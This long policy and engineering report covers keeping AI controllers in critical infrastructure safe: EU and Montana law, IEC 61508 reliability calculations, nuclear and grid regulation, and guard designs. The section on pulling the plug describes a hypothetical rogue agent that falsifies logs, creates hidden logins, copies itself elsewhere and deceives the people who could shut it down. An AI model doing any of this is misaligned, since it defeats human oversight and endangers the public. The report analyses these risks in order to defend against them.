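A high-risk system placed on the market before the deadline is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells a single unit of a controller in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the requirements. A utility that buys one in 2035 has no duties under Article 26 for it. Vendors therefore have an incentive to sell one unit before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes. Systems intended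 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of age, which might cover some municipal utilities but not private ones.

The exemption will probably matter less for language models than for conventional predictive systems. Developers replace language models often, and putting a new model in a product could easily count as a significant change. By contrast, a small model that regulates a pump may run unchanged for twenty years.

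Harmonised standards should define what "appropriate" means for providers. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. In May 2026, the European standards bodies sent a draft of one such standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), to their members for comment. It covers the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It is still a draft, the EU has not harmonised it, and its listed publication date is 12 January 2027. If that date holds, providers will have almost eleven months to apply it before the infrastructure duties begin.

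The draft covers five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a ready-made component used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidential information
- flaws in the model itself

For each, a provider must consider how to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve it, and how to control its effects. Further chapters cover threats to generative models, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. This is much closer than Article 15 to something an engineer can use. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may substitute another and justify the choice in its documentation.

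CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 acknowledges that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack. It reasonably leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, but that excludes much of an execution boundary, such as separate accounts, firewalls and controller permissions. A provider could follow prEN 18282 in full, and its customer could still log the AI agent in with an operator's password.

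### The shutdown clause that Montana removed

Montana's law is much shorter, and its history shows how easily a requirement for a working control can become a requirement for a document. The bill that became the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limited government. It declared a right to own and use computing resources, and let the state restrict that right only where demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Section 4 balanced this with a safety duty for critical infrastructure under AI control.

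The version first introduced in the Montana Legislature required anyone using AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable the AI's control and revert to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". When carrying out a full shutdown, they had to consider the disruption it might cause. They also had to maintain, review every year and test a policy that included a fallback for running the facility without the AI.

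The clause was good in most respects. It required the ability to switch the AI off, accounted for the harm that switching off can itself do, and made the operator test the alternative. Its weak point was the word "reasonable", which would have needed a number for each facility. Even so, an inspector could have visited a water plant, asked the staff to disconnect the AI, and watched whether the water kept flowing.

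Legislators deleted all three parts. The enacted section, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), requires only that the operator "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the change as softening the rule from requiring a shutdown action to requiring a policy.

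The enacted duty is weaker than even that description suggests:

- The operator writes the policy after the AI is already in control, and the section sets no deadline.
- The operator doesn't have to test the policy, and arguably doesn't have to follow it, since the duty is to "develop" one.
- A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.
- The Act names no inspector and sets no penalty.
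- One of the frameworks it lists, "ISO/IEC 4200", appears to be a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

The amended bill also narrowed the range of AI it covers. The duty applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The Act doesn't define "consequential decision", a phrase Colorado's 2024 AI law used for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it is unclear whether opening a valve would count. The Montana Act also exempts AI that performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, prepares an assessment or detects patterns in decisions, a list that closely resembles one in the EU's Act. A vendor might well argue that adjusting a pump's speed is a narrow procedural task.

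The deletion may make a future shutdown rule harder to adopt. The original bill's list of compelling interests that justify restricting the use of computers included making sure that AI-controlled infrastructure "can be shut down" and returned to human control. The enacted list replaces that item with the development of a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a Montana city or agency could still argue that a shutdown requirement serves a compelling interest, but it would be arguing for an interest that the legislature had considered and removed.

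### Why US officials can't simply pull the plug

If an operator has no working off switch of its own, US authorities may not be able to cut the electricity quickly and legally. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law."

The study is about loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. Cutting the power is the last of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise. Each of the earlier ones can fail too:

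| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its logins | Developer or cloud provider | It holds logins that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
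| 5. Compel others to cut its network links | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre | Many private companies must act, and one missed link is enough |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It creates new logins for itself, so nobody has a full list of them to revoke. The developer has no control over the firm's version of the model. The agent feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows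 nothing wrong.

The study argues that safeguard failures aren't independent when the AI is an adversary, because a capable system could make many safeguards fail together by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown. This is plausible, and it weakens any safety case that multiplies the small failure probabilities of several barriers. The argument is much weaker for a barrier that the AI can't influence, such as a data diode.

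The scenario is deliberately a moderate emergency, in which the law still matters. If civilisation were plainly at stake, the reasoning goes, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reported that the rules of the US power grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. If private firms won't act, the realistic route is a court order, and by the time a judge issues one, the agent may have copied itself elsewhere.

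The study identifies five failure modes that could defeat a shutdown order. One is the difficulty of finding the hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the data centres where developers train their models. Another is backup power. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply, so an order to the electricity company would have achieved little. A third is legal and institutional uncertainty, since officials would have to establish during the emergency that they had the authority to act.

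Colgan and colleagues caution that cutting the power is unlikely to work at all if an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. That would limit how much a better law could achieve.

Giving officials the authority to order a fast disconnection also carries risks. A shared data centre may host a hospital's records or a utility's control software alongside the rogue agent, and cutting the supply would stop them all. An attacker who forged or provoked an order could cause the kind of outage that the authority was meant to prevent. Safeguards against a mistaken order take time, which the study finds is lacking.

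The study gives utilities a strong reason to put the boundary at their own equipment, where it works without anyone having to find the agent's server, persuade its owner or wait for a judge's ruling. Utilities can do this themselves without new legislation.

### The call for a kill switch in Congress

After AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, called for a kill switch. If a law only gave an official the authority to order a shutdown, a utility that received the order would still need a working way to disconnect its AI and a fallback to run the plant. Montana's original bill required both. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

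## Safety functions in process plants and nuclear stations

The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but leaves the numerical level to standards that are still drafts. Engineers in chemical plants, refineries and power stations have long been able to use IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment, to calculate how often a protective device may fail.

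The standard is built around the safety function, a dedicated protective action that brings a process to a safe state when a particular hazard threatens. In a hypothetical chemical plant, steam heats a liquid in a closed vessel, and a control system adjusts the steam to hold the pressure at 6 bar. If the pressure reaches 9 bar, a separate protective system shuts the steam valve, whatever the control system is doing. Engineers call this a trip. Unlike the dam controller that rejects an agent's command, the trip responds only to measured pressure, so it also works when something other than a command causes the pressure to rise.

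### Setting the required reliability

To decide how reliable the trip must be, engineers first estimate how often the vessel would burst without it. If the control system would lose control of the pressure once in ten years, and the vessel would burst each time, there would be one burst every ten years. If the company tolerates at most one burst in 2,000 years, the trip may fail at most one in 200 times that it is needed, a probability of 0.005.

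IEC 61508 sorts requirements for safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It rates a trip needed at most once a year by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), and a function that operates more often or continuously by its dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
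| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel needs a SIL 2 trip. To find out whether it has one, engineers need to know how often the steam valve will be stuck open when the trip tries to shut it. A stuck valve looks exactly like a working one until someone tests it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden in this way, and T the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the valve has failed is zero. It then grows almost in a straight line to λT just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

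PFD ≈ λT/2

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a yearly test (every 8,760 hours) gives a PFD of about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band and just inside the company's limit. A monthly test gives about 0.00037, in the SIL 3 band.

The company can't call the trip SIL 3 on this measure alone. At higher levels the standard also requires more tolerance of hardware faults, which often means a second device. It requires stricter development methods too, because testing for stuck valves doesn't correct design mistakes. The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure. If the monthly test misses a tenth of them, and those are found only in an overhaul every ten years, the average PFD rises to about 0.0047, slightly worse than with a perfect test once a year.

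### Why protection stays separate from control

With a yearly test, the vessel should burst about once in 2,300 years, because the control system fails once in ten years and the trip then fails about once in 230 times. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. If both systems read the same pressure sensor and it sticks at 6 bar, the control system keeps adding steam and the trip does not detect the rising pressure, so a single fault both creates the need for the trip and disables it. A fault in a shared computer, power supply or valve can do the same.

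IEC 61508 therefore requires the protection to be separate from and independent of any control system that engineers have not built to safety standards. However well such a control system performs, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

Under that rule, the company can let an AI system control the steam without proving that it is extremely reliable, as long as the trip is independent. But the company still needs evidence about how often the AI will make the trip necessary. Suppose the AI saves energy by running the vessel close to its limits, so the pressure reaches 9 bar once a month. If the valve fails silently, the next emergency will probably come before the next yearly test. The vessel would then burst almost as often as the valve fails, about once in 120 years. The risk has risen almost twentyfold, although the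 trip is unchanged. Because the plant now needs the trip more than once a year, the hourly column applies, and the same valve falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

Separation can also fail through deliberate interference. In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and used malware, later named Triton, to try to reprogram its safety controllers. The controllers' internal checks detected an inconsistency and shut the process down. FireEye, the security company that investigated, judged that the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

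The Triton attackers had reached the computer that engineers used to program the controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes. A safety system with its own sensors and valves can still share a route through which someone can alter its program, which violates Anderson's requirement that the mechanism resist tampering. The attack involved no AI, and one incident can't show how common such weaknesses are. But an AI agent with a login to that computer would have had the same opportunity as the attackers, so operators should check for such a route before giving an agent access to engineering computers.

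### What testing can show about a learned model

A company that instead wanted a learned model to decide when to trip would have to show that the model itself is reliable enough.

If a system fails at a constant rate r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). At r = 3/n this chance is about 5%, so an engineer who has seen n hours without failure can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for continuous operation, takes 30 million hours without failure, or about 3,400 years. A single failure during that time weakens the result, and if engineers correct the fault, they have a new system to test.

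Under the same formula, the steam valve needs three million hours, which a thousand valves can accumulate in about four months. Valves fail mostly through wear, dirt and corrosion, so each one is a largely separate trial. A thousand copies of one AI model, however, have the same weights and give the same wrong answer to the same readings, so running them in parallel helps only to the extent that they meet different situations.

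Monthly tests confirm that a valve has not deteriorated since last month, but they don't help in the same way with a model. A fault in the model may have been present since training and appear only when a particular combination of readings occurs. Repeating the same test inputs will normally produce the same outputs.

Two papers from 1993 explain why very high reliability is hard to demonstrate for software in general. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough for the most critical uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also considered running several separately written programs side by side. The benefit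 depends on the programs failing independently, and no practical experiment can confirm their independence when failures must be so rare.

For conventional software, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods to supplement testing. As with airliners, much of the confidence in such software comes from understanding its design, and engineers lack that understanding of a learned model.

Testing can still support a modest claim. The 3/n rule also applies to emergencies, so 300 realistic trials without a failure support a PFD below 0.01, and 3,000 support one below 0.001. A simulator might run them in a day. But the trials must resemble the emergencies the plant will have, in roughly the right proportions. That is plausible for a well-understood vessel but much less so for a whole refinery.

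### Standards for AI in safety functions

Mature safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report numbered TR 5469. It covers three arrangements. At the chemical plant, these would be:

- a learned model that decides when to trip the vessel
- a conventional trip that protects a vessel whose heating an AI system controls
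- an AI system that helps engineers to design or write the trip.

The conventional trip is the easiest to assess, because engineers can apply IEC 61508 to it much as they always have. An AI system that only helps design the trip could still introduce an error that goes unnoticed for years.

Engineers may be able to show that a learned model inside the safety function is complete enough to satisfy existing standards if they know the physical relationship between the readings and the danger. ISO/IEC considers this hard where no scientific model of the process exists. A model that keeps learning during operation is also a problem because its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into classes by how far existing standards can apply to them, sorts uses into levels by their effect on the system, and compares the risk of each combination.

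TR 5469 provides information rather than requirements, so a company can't comply with it. ISO and IEC are preparing requirements in a technical specification, TS 22440. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 as covering the same three arrangements, for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

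### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators have explained their thinking on AI in more detail, but they have not set binding limits for it. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that engineers currently have no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. Without that probability, engineers cannot include the component in a SIL calculation, so the paper suggests that reliability may have to come from the surrounding architecture.

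One suggestion is to let conventional systems limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output in the permitted range is safe, the AI can choose badly without causing an accident. Other suggestions are to use the simplest technology that will do the job and to provide several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends entirely on one layer.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI by the consequences of failure and how independently the AI acts. The most demanding group includes AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, whose outputs a person may be unable to check in time. In this group, either the AI must work properly or more robust systems must contain its failures. For some applications, the consequences of failure could be so severe that an operator would struggle to justify using AI at all.

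The regulators also see AI as a way to reduce some risks. Workers handle some radioactive materials through gloves built into a sealed box. An AI-controlled machine might take over this work, and the reduction in the workers' radiation dose could be well worth the small risk that the machine damages the box.

They are less confident about relying on people as a backup. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and quickly recognise a malfunction. Few AI systems can be understood this well, so an operator may doubt a correct output or stop checking after months of good performance.

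According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. Later statements have mostly confirmed that existing rules can accommodate AI. The US regulator, the NRC, examined its regulations and more than 500 guides, and reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, with some areas that might need clarification. In Britain, an operator must show that it has reduced risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, whatever technology it uses. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK regulator on trial discussions of two image-analysis systems, found no fundamental reason why the proposed approach would conflict with that framework. The report, which is not a formal regulatory position, suggests that operators may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until they understand an AI system's risks better.

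A flexible framework doesn't specify what evidence an operator will need. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, makes some progress by considering whether a conventional monitor or a person would notice the AI's failure. If a system's failure could significantly affect a safety function, the system gets a medium risk rating when the failure is detectable and a high one when it is not. A model that reports a plausible but false temperature is therefore rated riskier than one that crashes. Adelard thinks AI may be infeasible for some safety-critical applications and judges current AI standards too immature to provide a solid foundation.

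Nuclear operators have so far put few AI systems into operation, especially to support safety functions. Projects in 2026 mostly concerned advice and monitoring. In August, World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reported the launch of an AI assistant for American plants. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how regulators and companies worked through a mock safety case for an AI system that monitors live plant data for anomalies.

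### Guards, and what they need to see

Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to surround AI with simpler guards fits this approach well. They call a system "assuredly guarded" if the guard can enforce safety without using machine learning to perceive the world or choose an action. Their example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect that the drone is leaving, and conventional guidance can turn it back.

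Process plants often offer similar opportunities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe "viability domains", regions of operation in which a system remains safe. A guard can judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, much as a vet can monitor an animal's health by its temperature, pulse and breathing. It does not need a detailed model of the core, and it needs no knowledge of how the AI works. (Filters that correct a learned controller's commands on an electricity grid need a more detailed model.)

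Nuclear stations protect the plant in layers. The operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers rely on the shutdown system to guarantee safety, while the limitation system reduces how often the plant has to be shut down.

The chemical company could use the same design to contain an AI that pushes the pressure too high. A conventional limiter might cut the steam flow at 7.5 bar, before the trip at 9 bar. If the limiter stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous rises in pressure, the plant would need the trip about once in eight years instead of once a month. The limiter and the trip would need separate sensors, because one bad reading from a shared sensor could defeat both.

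A guard, however, depends on the accuracy of its information. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, including as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never established where she was heading. A guard that checked the car's planned movements against the same faulty information could have approved the movement that killed her.

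MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that used no machine learning, could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, which contributed to two fatal crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the crashes to safety requirements that did not deal with such a fault. By their account, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements, and the failures have come from missing or mistaken requirements. This somewhat weakens the case for guards, because a simple guard makes verification much easier but engineers can still choose the wrong thing for it to check.

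Adding a second AI system as a guard seems attractive where simple measurements are not enough, but engineers have no sound basis for claiming the full reliability figure they get by multiplying the two systems' failure rates. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands, multiplication gives a joint failure only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this argument naive, for much the same reason as Butler and Finelli. Some situations are hard to interpret and may confuse both systems at once.

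### The cost of spurious trips

A guard can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Such a spurious trip stops production and can create new risks, even if it seems cautious. Emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant is disruptive and expensive, and it does not end the danger immediately, because the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. Depending on the plant's condition, expert operators may have to help bring it to a fully safe state.

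CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance, but never sends a command to the plant. The turbine then trips spuriously more often, which can also trip the reactor and place needless demands on its protection system. Limiting the AI's access to the controls would not prevent this. A person needs to assess the recommendation, and the station should count the trips afterwards.

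Plants reduce spurious trips by using several sensors and applying voting logic to their signals. The figures below cover only the sensors. They assume that failures are independent and that each sensor has the same rate of hidden dangerous failures as the steam valve, is tested yearly, and gives one false trip signal in ten years.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real emergency | Spurious trips |
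|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 | Once in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.00003 | Once in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.0088 | Very rare |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.00008 | Very rare |

Three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote do well on both measures, so safety engineers often choose them. However, this result is optimistic because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. If one in twenty dangerous failures affects every sensor at once, perhaps because a technician miscalibrated them all, the chance of missing an emergency rises to between 0.0002 and 0.0003 for both the second and the fourth arrangement.

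Avoiding spurious trips is harder for a learned detector because it makes so many decisions. Suppose the chemical company connects one directly to the steam valve, and the detector checks the vessel every second. If it gives a false alarm once in a million checks, and the false alarms are spread out, it will trip the plant about 32 times a year. To cause only one spurious trip in ten years, it would have to give a false alarm less than once in about 300 million checks. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out brief errors, but not repeated false alarms caused by an unusual but harmless condition.

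Adelard warns that frequent false positives can strain operators and other plant systems even when the AI has no safety role. Staff who face a needless shutdown every other week will be tempted to raise the detector's threshold or disconnect it. The company could instead let the detector sound an alarm or gently reduce the heating, and keep the conventional trip at 9 bar. Whether an alarm gives an operator enough time to act depends on the process safety time, the interval between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes.

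## Checking a learned controller's commands on an electricity grid

The trip on the chemical company's vessel needs only a pressure reading. An electricity grid is harder to guard, because a command at one substation changes voltages and power flows at others. A component that checks such a command has to predict those changes, so it needs a model of the grid, and the model can be wrong.

### How grid operators use AI today

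Grid operators use AI mainly to forecast and advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes two machine-learning tools in use. Up to a week ahead, one forecasts how much charge the state's grid batteries will hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find the faulty input data behind odd market prices, because some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The review lists real-time advice from a language model, such as when to disconnect customers in an emergency, only as a potential use.

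PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, uses an AI tool to review applications to connect new power stations. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), expects AI to help with forecasts, outage planning and operator training, but says, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

In March, the research institute EPRI (2026) demonstrated several assistants, including aLLarMa, which answers operators' plain-English questions about grid alarms. A recent version also suggests basic actions. aLLarMa keeps operational data apart from the language model, and EPRI claims that its built-in guardrails eliminate hallucinations. Even if they do, aLLarMa can suggest a poor action from an accurate summary of the alarms, so the operator has to judge each suggestion.

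That judgement is difficult to review afterwards. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Wilden names this as one limit on wider use.

Learned controllers that set voltages or reroute power by switching lines (topology control) still run mostly in simulators. ERCOT, PJM and EPRI do not describe any that send commands to a live grid.

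### What NERC's standards require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the companies that own and run the main power grid. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover computer security, apply to a device if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A learned voltage controller would normally meet that test, but a week-ahead forecasting model normally would not, even though a bad forecast can leave a region short of power.

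Companies then sort their systems into low, medium and high impact. For medium- and high-impact systems, they must block network traffic that has no documented purpose, control who has access, keep security logs, and record and authorise changes to software. People who log in remotely need a password and a second proof of identity.

Low-impact systems are subject to far fewer requirements, even though these systems matter more every year. According to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), most of the operational technology that runs the grid now falls outside the medium- and high-impact rules. Much of it is at solar, wind and battery sites, where outside companies often have remote access. An attacker who took over many of these sites at once could do as much damage as one who took over a large power station. A faulty learned controller could do the same if a vendor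 had installed it at all of those sites. A rule published in March (Federal Register, 2026) tightens security for low-impact systems, for instance by covering the detection of malicious communications. NERC notes that the latest revisions still only suggest a second proof of identity for these systems.

These rules cover security but don't address whether a command is sensible. A utility could install a learned controller behind a firewall, log every change to it and comply fully, and the controller could still order a dangerous voltage. Other NERC standards require operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, keep it within its limits, and staff control rooms with certified people. The utility is therefore responsible for the voltage, but it may decide whether to put a filter between the AI and the equipment.

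NERC's current recommendations, which Buchanan (2026) presented in July in *CIP Roadmap*, concern remote logins, encryption and cloud services, and include no plans for an AI-specific standard. In an industry survey with 88 responses, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 security risks.

The work on cloud services may affect AI the most. ERCOT says the CIP definitions may need revision before grid operators can properly use cloud computing for their protected systems. This obstacle helps keep remotely hosted AI models away from grid controls, although nobody designed it for that purpose. NERC has made the revision a high priority, and once it is finished, utilities will need a barrier designed to keep those models out.

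### Three ways to check a command

Suppose a learned controller manages the voltage at a substation. Engineers express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.040 means 4% above nominal. The voltage is now 1.040, and the limit is 1.050. The controller can raise the voltage by injecting reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Each extra MVAr, the unit of reactive power, raises the voltage here by 0.004. The controller issues a command to inject 5 MVAr more, which would raise the voltage to 1.060.

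Engineers have at least three established designs for handling this request. All of them replace or change a bad command, whereas Schneider's monitors could only halt the system. The difference matters on a grid because the voltage keeps changing after the controller stops.

**Simplex** switches to a controller that engineers already trust. Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), with the Boeing 777 as one example: its sophisticated flight controller has a simpler backup based on the older 747. At the substation, it would work like this:

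1. Engineers choose a conventional voltage regulator as the trusted controller.
2. They work out from which conditions the regulator can always keep the voltage within its limit. Suppose it can do so if it takes over at 1.046 or below.
3. Before each command takes effect, a small program predicts the resulting voltage.
4. If the prediction is above 1.046, the program discards the command and gives control to the regulator.

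The requested 5 MVAr is predicted to raise the voltage to 1.060, so the regulator takes over while the voltage is still 1.040. The switching point has to be below the real limit because the regulator takes time to respond. If the program waited until 1.050, a sudden drop in demand could push the voltage over the limit first.

Simplex guarantees that the voltage stays within its limit whatever the AI does, as long as the regulator works, the prediction is right and the switch happens in time. Engineers need to analyse only the regulator and the switching program. But after one bad request, the operator loses all the benefits of the AI until a person or a carefully designed rule switches it back on.

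**Shielding** leaves the AI in control but blocks its unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes two versions. A shield can give the AI a list of safe actions, or it can check the AI's chosen action and replace it if necessary. If the substation's equipment works in steps of 1 MVAr, the shield would permit increases of 0, 1 or 2 MVAr and block increases of 3, 4 or 5.

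A good shield checks the effects of a command beyond the next step. For example, two power lines might supply a town, each able to carry 100 MW. The town uses 90 MW now and will use 120 MW in an hour. The AI controller issues a command to disconnect one line, which then can't be reconnected for two hours. A shield that checked only the next few minutes would allow this, because the remaining line can carry 90 MW. An hour later, that line would be overloaded, and the controller couldn't reconnect the other one for another hour.

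Alshiekh and colleagues avoid such traps by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. Their method works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the surroundings could force the controller into one. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to any of these states, as well as to the forbidden states themselves. The guarantee has no time limit, but it holds only for behaviour that the model includes. If the model leaves out the two-hour delay, the shield will permit the disconnection. The method must also consider every relevant state, and the number of states grows extremely fast with the size of the grid.

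**A control barrier function** measures how far the system is from danger and limits how quickly it may get closer. Ames and colleagues set out the theory in *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications* (2019). Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. At the substation, with voltage V, it can be the remaining room:

h = 1.050 − V

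In continuous time, the filter must keep the rate of change of h above a bound that tightens near the limit:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that engineers choose. A controller that acts in steps uses a similar inequality, in which γ is between 0 and 1:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

If h is zero or more now, the right-hand side is also zero or more, so h can't be negative at the next step or, by the same reasoning, at any later step. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to the AI's request.

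When h is 0.010, a command of u MVAr reduces it to 0.010 − 0.004u, so the inequality becomes u ≤ 2.5γ. If γ is 1, the filter reduces the request from 5 to 2.5 MVAr and the voltage reaches the limit of exactly 1.050. If γ is 0.5, the filter allows 1.25 MVAr, then 0.625 at the next step, and the voltage approaches the limit more and more slowly.

The same inequality helps when something else has already pushed the voltage too high. At 1.060, h is −0.010, and with γ at 0.5 the filter requires the equipment to absorb at least 1.25 MVAr. If the equipment can absorb only 1 MVAr, no command satisfies the inequality. Programmers often let the filter violate the inequality by a small amount, called slack, so that it can still send a command, but the guarantee doesn't hold while the filter uses any slack.

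| Design | Response to a bad command | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Gives control to a conventional controller | The system stays within its limits whatever the AI requests | The conventional controller works and takes over early enough |
| Shielding | Removes or replaces the action | No permitted action leads to a forbidden state, now or later | The model includes everything relevant, and a safe action exists |
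| Control barrier function | Changes the command as little as possible | The distance from the limit never falls below zero | The measurements and model are accurate, and the equipment can deliver the correction |

### What happens when the model is wrong

The filter's result of 2.5 MVAr assumes that the voltage is 1.040 and that each MVAr adds 0.004. If the measurement can be off by 0.004 and each MVAr can add up to 0.006, the voltage might already be 1.044, and 2.5 MVAr could raise it to 1.059. That is well over the limit, even though the filter worked as designed.

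To be safe, the filter has to assume the worst case for both the voltage measurement and the command's effect on voltage. That leaves room for a rise of 1.050 − 1.044 = 0.006. At 0.006 per MVAr, only 1.0 MVAr is certain to stay within the limit, which is 60% less than the filter could permit without the uncertainty. If the measurement was right and the effect was really 0.004 per MVAr, the voltage ends at 1.044 and the operator has given up useful capacity unnecessarily.

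The higher figure is plausible. The effect of reactive power on voltage is roughly the inverse of the grid's strength at that point, measured in MVA. An effect of 0.004 corresponds to a strength of 250 MVA, and 0.006 to about 167 MVA. Losing a line could cause that change instantly. If a second line failed and the effect rose to 0.008, even the cautious command of 1.0 MVAr could bring the voltage to 1.052. The filter therefore needs accurate data on which lines are connected, because a false report about a breaker could lead it to allow an unsafe command.

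A neighbouring controller can also defeat the filter. Suppose two learned controllers serve the same substation, each with its own filter. Both filters read a voltage of 1.040 and allow 2.5 MVAr. Together the controllers add 5 MVAr and raise the voltage to 1.060, which each filter was meant to prevent. Monitors that enforce separate rules combine well, but each of these filters allocates the same 0.010 of room without accounting for the other. The engineers could give each controller half of that room or use a single filter for both.

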